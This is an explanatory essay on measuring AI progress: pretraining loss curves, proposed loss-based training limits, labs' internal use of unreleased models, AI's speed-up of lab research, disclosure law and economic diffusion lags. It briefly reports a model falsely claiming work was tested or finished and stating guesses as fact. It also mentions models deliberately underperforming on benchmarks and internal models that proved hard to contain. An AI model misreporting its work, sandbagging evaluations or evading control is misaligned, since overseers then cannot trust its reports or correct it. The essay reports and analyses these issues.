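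Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Loss fell by a very large amount between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and the internal model scored better still.

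The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Newer models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code might exaggerate their general improvement. The same blog notes that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into tokens, and that OpenAI admitted the test text was small. Ivanov's results make the worry about code less pressing, because the choice of text made little difference when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text for 19 models with public weights. But OpenAI's models weren't among them, and nobody outside the company can repeat its test.

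Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026, in a reply to Pachocki by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The curve also shows loss falling over time. Techkoll reports that METR thought the decline had probably sped up in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling. The companies used different texts, so their curves can't show which has the better base model.

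### Did progress speed up in 2026?

A much faster fall in loss ought to make models more capable, and one might expect a matching bend in the indices. METR found none at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, according to Techkoll's account of a note that METR published on 5 December. The two kinds of measure had already disagreed in 2024, in the opposite direction:

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Best score on the ECI |
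|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Falling about 0.022 a year | Rising about 6 points a year |
| September 2024 to early 2026 | Falling about 0.022 a year | Rising about 14 points a year |
| Since February 2026 | Falling about 0.156 a year | No matching break in the trend |

Someone who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed the acceleration that came with reasoning models. In 2026, the same person would have reported a dramatic change, while someone tracking the ECI would have seen nothing unusual.

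METR's note offers a possible explanation. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, but on most benchmarks the finished model can write a great deal before it answers, and models differ in how much this helps them. A developer can therefore raise benchmark scores with little change in loss by teaching its models to use the extra writing better. METR hypothesizes that the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of this writing has shifted over time at OpenAI.

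Capability scores can rise even when loss stays roughly the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with similar losses, GPT-4o, which scored 127 on capability, and the reasoning model o3, which scored 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. It is harder to explain why capability scores didn't rise faster when pretraining later improved. If better base models still help, then either other sources of progress slowed at the same time, the benefits of better pretraining haven't yet appeared in the scores, or the indices are insensitive to what the new models do better.

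Ivanov estimated how much progress occurs without any change in loss. A regression predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, with the loss adjusted for differences in how models divide text. Among the 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026, so most predate any effects of the newest pretraining methods. The leading companies' closed models may also behave differently.

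OpenAI's loss may have fallen so suddenly because AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them, which is the feedback loop that theories of takeoff rely on. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's chart. In gw's account, OpenAI then had two years of unused improvements and a large stock of computing power to apply, and five or six months was enough time to train the next big model. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

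There is some support for the idea that delays at OpenAI pushed work from 2024 and 2025 into 2026. Over the three and a half years before the break and the six months after it, loss fell by an average of about 0.039 a year, less than twice the earlier rate. If the work was delayed, that average describes the underlying pace better than the rate before or after the break. Anthropic's steadier curve also suggests a cause particular to OpenAI. But delays at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, if that weaker change is real.

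A similar argument can be made about the indices. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) looked at each company's models separately and found one acceleration of about two times at each, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. The industry's best score didn't speed up twice, because a different company was setting it each time. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier. If so, people who attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding assistants have to explain why a similar one occurred at OpenAI in 2024, when the assistants were much weaker.

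Both critics describe one-time gains, whereas a self-reinforcing takeoff would produce repeated accelerations at several companies, continuing after any backlog had run out. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should return to a slower decline once the company has applied its delayed improvements. If AI research assistance is the main cause, the steep decline should last or become steeper, and other developers' loss curves should steepen too. A few months of data from one company, with a weaker change at another, are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

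### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the curve partly to propose that developers use it to agree on "common limits", which would be based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

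The case for using loss is that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, so a limit on loss could restrain abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Loss also works the same way as a measure however much of the development AI systems do themselves. Pachocki expected that at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, models would have further transformative capabilities and be more aware that they are being tested, while methods for auditing them would be weaker. A developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks at METR's post-February rate, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate. A rule that depended on a yearly review could miss it.

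Companies could share a limit only if their figures were comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their average losses per token would be 0.90 and 0.69, so the second model would seem much closer to the limit without being any better. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

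Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the publication and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability, including on the ECI, but almost no change in loss. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time developing better training methods to use once the limit was lifted.

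Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and the proposal did mention "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how much to rely on loss. Ivanov's estimate suggests that Kaplan's objection is substantial. If the results for open-weight models carried over, freezing loss would only about halve the rate of progress. Companies unable to improve pretraining would probably also put more effort into everything else, reducing the slowdown.

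In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They think this researcher could then probably build smarter systems despite a limit on pre-training perplexity.

A company could cheat by making its model's measured loss worse without making the model less capable. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An inspector would notice that trick. Subtler changes to the training data or the prediction task might raise the measured loss without an obvious sign of bad faith, so auditors would need access to the training methods and the ability to test for hidden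 capabilities. A company can also cheat on a benchmark by having its model underperform on purpose.

They worry more about the unused training methods. During a pause at the limit, researchers would keep finding improvements that nobody was allowed to apply to a frontier model. Someone could steal these improvements, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended or when it broke the agreement. Progress would then be slow at first and very fast later. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection and prefers limits on computing power. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time and a first standard can be improved, but they would like it to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

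Such a pause would make the measures of takeoff disagree even more. If every company stopped at a loss of 0.70 for a year, anyone tracking loss would see takeoff halt and then perhaps resume with a sudden drop. If Ivanov's estimate held, the ECI would meanwhile rise by about seven points. Davidson's share of automatable tasks might rise by more or less than either figure suggests, because it also depends on prices and on how much adaptation each job needs. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a fall in loss, or a gain in index points, into a share of the economy's cognitive work. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. In 2026, whether capability was accelerating depended on the measure, so a claim that it is accelerating is incomplete unless it names one.

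## AI systems in use inside laboratories before release

Most of the scores described so far belong to models that anyone can pay to use or that a developer chose to report on. A laboratory's strongest model may not fall into either group. Staff can use a new model for weeks or months before customers do, and some models never go on sale.

### From training to release

If a company trains a model that is better than the one its staff had, they use it in their own work, much of which is building the next model. The company releases the model only after it has finished its safety tests, found enough chips to serve customers, set a price and decided how much it wants rivals to see.

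Staff at Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and how the company tested it. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before. Its April risk update described heavy internal use for coding and generating data. The code and data can be used directly in a successor, so Mythos Preview could help with later models while hardly anyone outside the company had access to it.

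Anthropic was more cautious with a stronger model, Model 2, starting with a limited internal deployment where it had better controls. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes this but notes that the review before internal use is much shorter than the one before release and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions. If internal deployment is the more dangerous stage, the longer review should arguably come before it. But a longer review would delay the research that the model is meant to speed up, which gives a company competing with others a reason to keep the review short.

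Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release mainly because of cybersecurity concerns. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in defence. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

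Computing capacity and price can delay a release even when the model is safe. Chips that are running a model for customers can't train the next one at the same time. A model that costs too much for most customers may still be worth running for a few hundred researchers, especially if their work determines how good the company's next product is.

Labs also have a reason to delay release because rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs. To make this harder, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Claude writes between steps of a task, since the original wording would help make a copy smarter, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier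 models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Even a general release can leave part of the gap open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but a weaker model may answer requests about cybersecurity, biology or the development of frontier AI. Anthropic says it restricts requests about frontier AI development because of the risk of speeding up other developers. Its own researchers used Mythos 5 extensively for AI research before the release. The public therefore received the model without full use of its ability to do AI research, the ability that matters most for a feedback loop.

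### Release dates for named models

| Model | Use by the developer's staff | Access for others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Selected partners from April 2026, no general release |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for everyone, from 9 June 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 |
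| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 6 October 2026 | Unreleased when OpenAI posted its manuscripts |

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's system card on 7 April. The public first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, scored 161.3 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

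If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every three and a half months, as METR's recent trend suggests, fifteen weeks is about one doubling, though it matters little in a takeoff that lasts decades. The lead can also be larger than the calendar gap implies. By the previous section's estimate, Mythos Preview was about six months of normal progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on sale when staff began using Mythos Preview. The early version staff received may have been weaker than the final one.

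Model 2's existence became public on 14 August in a risk report that covered events only up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff nonetheless use it heavily to write software and generate training data.

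How far ahead Model 2 appears depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capabilities index it leads by 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, an internal test, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its researchers. thezvi suspects that the company didn't bother to give Model 2 many general skills because it was for internal work. If so, a general index would understate the abilities of the kind of model that might speed up AI research.

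OpenAI gave outsiders another way to judge an unreleased model when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is a strong result for research problems. Mathematicians could read the proofs without access to the model, but the proofs didn't show how well it would do at chemistry, fraud or AI research.

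By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have been wide. Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees' impressions are weaker evidence than test scores, and they can't be converted into months of progress. But if the companies did keep such models to themselves, internal models would no longer be just a few weeks ahead of public ones, and their lead could grow with every generation.

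### How national accounts record in-house work

Under the *System of National Accounts 2008*, the international manual for compiling GDP, statisticians count a company's in-house software and research as investment if the results will be useful for more than a year. They should value this work at its market price, but it rarely has one, so they add up the costs of producing it, including the cost of failed research. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, also values in-house software at cost.

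Suppose a company spends $2 billion on salaries and computing to develop one model, then another $2 billion the next year on a successor that can do ten times as much research. Recorded investment is the same in both years. If the company then uses the successor to do a $2 billion research programme for $1 billion, recorded investment falls by half unless the company spends the savings on something else. Greater capability would then reduce measured output, at least for a while.

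Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve the problem. When a better computer goes on sale, statisticians can compare its price and features with those of older computers and treat part of the difference as an improvement in quality. They can't do this for an unreleased model, because it has no price and no buyer has chosen it over an older one. The proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts are free to read, so they too enter GDP mainly through what the company spent producing them.

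Spending on these systems does appear in GDP. Data centres and chips count as investment, and researchers' salaries count as part of the cost of the software they write. When a country imports its chips, statisticians subtract the imports, so much of this spending adds to the GDP of the country that made them. Gross world product includes the chips wherever they are made. A construction boom is evidence of what companies expect AI to earn, but building the data centres could add the same amount to output whether they later produced a superhuman researcher or a disappointing chatbot.

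Most of the remaining evidence in the accounts comes from sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) put OpenAI's recent revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Few companies of that size have ever grown so fast. Yet $40 billion is about 0.04% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year, and all of that revenue comes from products that customers can already use. If an internal model helps to build a better product, the revenue arrives when that product sells, so the accounts don't show when the capability arose.

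### How much AI speeds up laboratory research

This blind spot matters most if unreleased models are speeding up work on their successors. Anthropic has published several figures that seem to answer the question, but they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 80% (May 2026) | Share of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
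| About 4 times (March 2026) | How much more research staff think they produce with Mythos Preview than without AI |
| 26% (August 2026) | Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads |
| Less than 2 times (April 2026) | Estimated effect of AI on the overall pace of Anthropic's progress |

The first three figures come from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. More code isn't necessarily better code, and some of it is extra work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't show that the engineer advanced AI research by four years.

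Later figures give more reason to doubt that code volume measures progress. In the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That is more than five times the previous quarter's figure. If code volume tracked the pace of research, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those three months as it would in more than a year at the previous quarter's pace.

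Work that AI hasn't sped up also limits the overall gain. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the limit:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that the faster tool affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that part. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the work would go only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into a limit like this, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

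People need to review the model's work because it makes errors. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as finished or checked. In one of them, Claude told a user that it had tested a change from end to end, but the change failed as soon as the user ran it. A count of Claude's lines of code includes the code from such a session without subtracting the time a person spends finding the mistake.

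The fourfold estimate is closer to what matters, but it is based on people's impressions, as the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) made a related criticism of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

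Faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they still have to test promising ideas in large experiments, which need scarce computing power. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic combined a fourfold gain in staff productivity with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. The result was an overall speed-up of less than 2. It estimated that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. A simple power law illustrates what this implies:

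Speed-up of progress = (gain in researchers' output)^e

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in output, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The 1.3 is an illustration, not Anthropic's own estimate, but it shows how staff can honestly report that their work has been transformed while the company's models improve only a little faster.

For more direct evidence, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that made Mythos Preview so strong, and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are secret. In the first weeks of internal use, staff also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed,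 and that some consisted of reliably carrying out a person's plan.

This evidence is also delayed. The improvement up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave. Mythos Preview's contribution can appear only in the models that followed, and Model 2's only in the models after it. Even a perfect capability measure would therefore detect a feedback loop one generation late.

Anthropic's August risk report still stated that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of progress compared with the period before AI began to help, but SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before because its best tests no longer register improvements. According to thezvi, Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. The danger it has in mind is an increase in effective scale of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year, and its tests were becoming less able to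 detect the much smaller changes that would come first.

In September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, a remarkable rise from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the company's researchers did as much as before and Claude's 26% was additional, total work would be 100/74 of its former level, or 35% higher. If Claude took over tasks that people used to lead, and those people did nothing else, the total would not have risen. The real effect depends on what the staff did with their time and on whether Claude led important or routine work.

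Google DeepMind's experience is a strong reason not to treat AI's share of code as a measure of progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code by October 2026, but the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

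A steady trend doesn't prove that AI made no difference. Commenting on Anthropic's similar trend, thezvi suggests that progress may be getting harder, so AI could be preventing a slowdown. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His claim needn't contradict the October finding, because a laboratory that releases models twice as often, with half as much improvement in each, isn't making faster progress. Alternatively, the effect may have become noticeable only in the autumn, but an interview is much weaker evidence for that than a change in the index would be.

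Outside assessments are also cautious. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks weren't hard enough to establish the model's limits. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American policy institute IFP, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but much less understanding of how far it will accelerate capabilities. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts were already divided. Some saw the start of full automation and others a mundane extension of existing software tools. The "mundane" view has since become hard to defend for coding. The evidence published up to August 2026 is consistent with a real speed-up in overall progress of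 less than two times, and most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### What outsiders are entitled to know

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is one of two sets of rules that give governments some information about internal deployment. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

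They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so it could use a model like Model 2 internally indefinitely without publishing a report. A company could also comply without revealing how much its models speed up research, because the law concerns risk.

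The European Union's rules depend more heavily on release. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models assess risks throughout a model's life. By the time they put the model on the market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that must describe how they have used it, including to develop other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about internal deployment, but often only once the model is released.

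The preamble to the AI Act makes a potentially important exception for a company's own model. The duties for models shouldn't apply if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that only schedules meetings would clearly qualify. A model that writes the training data for next year's commercial product is harder to classify. The company could argue that it never sold the internal model, and a regulator could reply that the product wouldn't exist without that model.

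Neither set of rules requires a company to tell the public when its staff began using a model. The 24 February date for Mythos Preview is known because Anthropic chose to publish it. Researchers measuring the gap between internal use and release across the industry have to rely on such disclosures, on leaks, and on work that reveals a model's existence, such as OpenAI's manuscripts. A company that wanted to conceal a large lead could therefore publish less.

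## Why economic effects follow capabilities with a delay

A new AI model's capabilities don't raise economic output until people use them to produce more. The diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability's existence and its wide use in the economy, lasted decades for earlier technologies. Better AI might reduce some causes of this lag, such as the need to rebuild a business around a new tool, but do little about others, such as the time it takes to build a power station.

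### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

The best-known example is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of electricity in factories, which Sytsma (2025) summarises in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, so the machines still had to stand where the shafts ran. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

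Computers followed a similar course. Businesses spent heavily on them in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity growth stayed slow. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and this became known as the Solow paradox. Productivity growth surged in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and most economists now attribute the surge to information technology. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the whole process at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

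The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why productivity can even seem to fall at first. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology has to spend money on redesigning its processes and retraining its staff. National accounts treat most of this spending as a running cost, although they record a new factory as investment.

Suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees have built something valuable. If the new process later allows the 100 employees to produce $12 million a year, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. This pattern is called the "productivity J-curve" because, on a chart, productivity dips and then climbs past its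 starting level.

Part of the J-curve is a measurement error. Statisticians could remove the dip by counting the new process as an asset, but the $12 million wouldn't arrive any sooner, because the reorganisation takes time.

The theory is hard to test early on, because one would expect flat productivity both at the bottom of a J-curve and from a technology that will never do much. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made this point about AI in February 2026, writing that there might or might not be a J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

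Studies of individual workplaces show that the same kind of tool can help or hinder, depending on the work. Brookings (2026) cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% on average, and much more for novices. In a METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. Those tools are far out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, but it does show that people can lose time when they add a capable tool to work they already do well.

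### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a unit of output costs $100 to produce, and AI eliminates the $30 cost of some of the tasks involved. If each unit still needs the same amount of every other task, it now costs $70, so the same resources can produce 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the whole economy's costs instead of a researcher's working time.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output from the same resources |
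|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

World output would double only if half of all costs disappeared. Even the factor of 1.43 in the example would be reached only if everyone whose work became free moved to the remaining tasks. A bookkeeper can't become a nurse overnight, so the full gain would take years of retraining and hiring.

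The estimated gain in output depends heavily on the assumption of fixed proportions. Economists often assume instead that people keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of task, and so buy much more of whatever becomes cheap. Making 30% of tasks ten times cheaper would then double output (10^0.3 ≈ 2), compared with a factor of 1.37 under fixed proportions. Making them 1,000 times cheaper would multiply output by about eight, compared with 1.43. The real economy is somewhere in between, because cheaper tasks can only partly replace other inputs. For example, better plans can reduce the number of bricks a house needs, but they can't replace all of them.

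Davidson's growth model has a bottleneck of this kind. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, while a measure of AI's total cognitive work would increase tenfold.

Still, a fourfold rise is two doublings, so this bottleneck wouldn't prevent world output from doubling in a year if the AI workforce arrived within that year and firms could use it immediately. Capital and technology also wouldn't stay fixed for long, since many of the AGIs would be working on both. The model gives a stronger reason to expect output to lag behind very large increases in cognitive labour than to stay near its present level.

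Economists disagree most about how much of the economy AI can affect. According to AI Frontiers, Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect tasks worth 5% of output. Even if those tasks became free, output would rise by only about 5%. Acemoglu expects much smaller savings, so he forecasts a productivity gain of 0.71% over a decade. Anton Korinek's scenarios include growth as high as 18% a year.

Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep moving up it. AI's results in research mathematics in 2026 partly support Korinek's view. A proof has a clear measure of success, but the link between a mathematician's first step and the finished proof is not simple. The mathematics results provide little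 evidence about teaching, where even experts may disagree about whether a lesson went well.

The forecasts collected in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, cover a similarly wide range. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US GDP by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs expects 7% for the world. The highest ten-year estimate for the United States is 45%, or about 3.8% a year, far below the 19% needed for GDP to double in four years. All these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, machines can do every human task, and the economy grows by at least 45% a year.

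### Regulation and construction

A hospital that wants software to read its scans may need a regulator to approve it as a medical device, an insurer to agree to pay for it, and a lawyer to work out who is liable if it misses a tumour. AI Frontiers describes AI as already more accurate than most radiologists at reading medical images, so accuracy may not be what holds it back. Health care makes up roughly 10% of GDP in rich countries, and if it adopts AI slowly while other industries become cheaper, its share of spending will grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it gives slow industries more weight in the economy's average productivity growth.

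Firms may hold back from using AI even where it is legal, because a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or damage their reputation. Regulation doesn't always slow adoption, though. Brookings suggests that shared standards could speed it up by sparing each buyer the work of investigating each product, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is mostly conceptual.

AI might also prepare an application for approval in a day instead of three months, but if the regulator requires patients to be followed for two years, the trial still takes two years. Better models therefore shorten some parts of the process much more than others. This is the same bottleneck problem as before, but it involves time instead of cost.

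Physical construction also limits how fast AI can spread. Sytsma cites a projection that data centres' worldwide electricity use may more than double by 2030, reaching what Japan uses today. Power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an essay in the IMF's magazine, Estevão (2026) cites an estimate that data centres may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, and warns that energy shortages could delay the spread of AI.

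Rising prices suggest that equipment is already in short supply. Computers and related equipment got cheaper for decades, but the economist Dean Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that their US prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses in parts of the country also couldn't find enough construction workers. Davidson had expected computing to keep getting cheaper, but noted that very high demand for AI chips might push prices back up. More expensive chips delay adoption because a firm won't automate a task if running the model costs more than paying a person.

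### What price indices miss

Statisticians calculate real output by using prices to combine very different products into one number. Suppose an economy produces only baskets of software and housing, in fixed proportions. Each basket costs $100, half for software and half for housing. If software becomes ten times cheaper to produce, the basket costs $55, and the same resources produce 1.82 times as many baskets. If software becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs slightly more than $50, and output nearly doubles. Software is a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but output is only 10% higher.

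People might instead buy far more software as it gets cheaper. Measured growth then depends heavily on which year's prices the statisticians use:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 units at $1 | 5,000 units at $0.01 |
| Housing | 50 units at $1 | 50 units at $1 |
| Total output at the old prices | $100 | $5,050 |
| Total output at the new prices | $50.50 | $100 |

Output grows about 50-fold at the old prices but only twofold at the new ones. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives a tenfold rise here. They repeat this for each pair of consecutive periods and link the results. If spending on software falls, its weight in later comparisons falls too, so another hundredfold improvement might barely affect the total.

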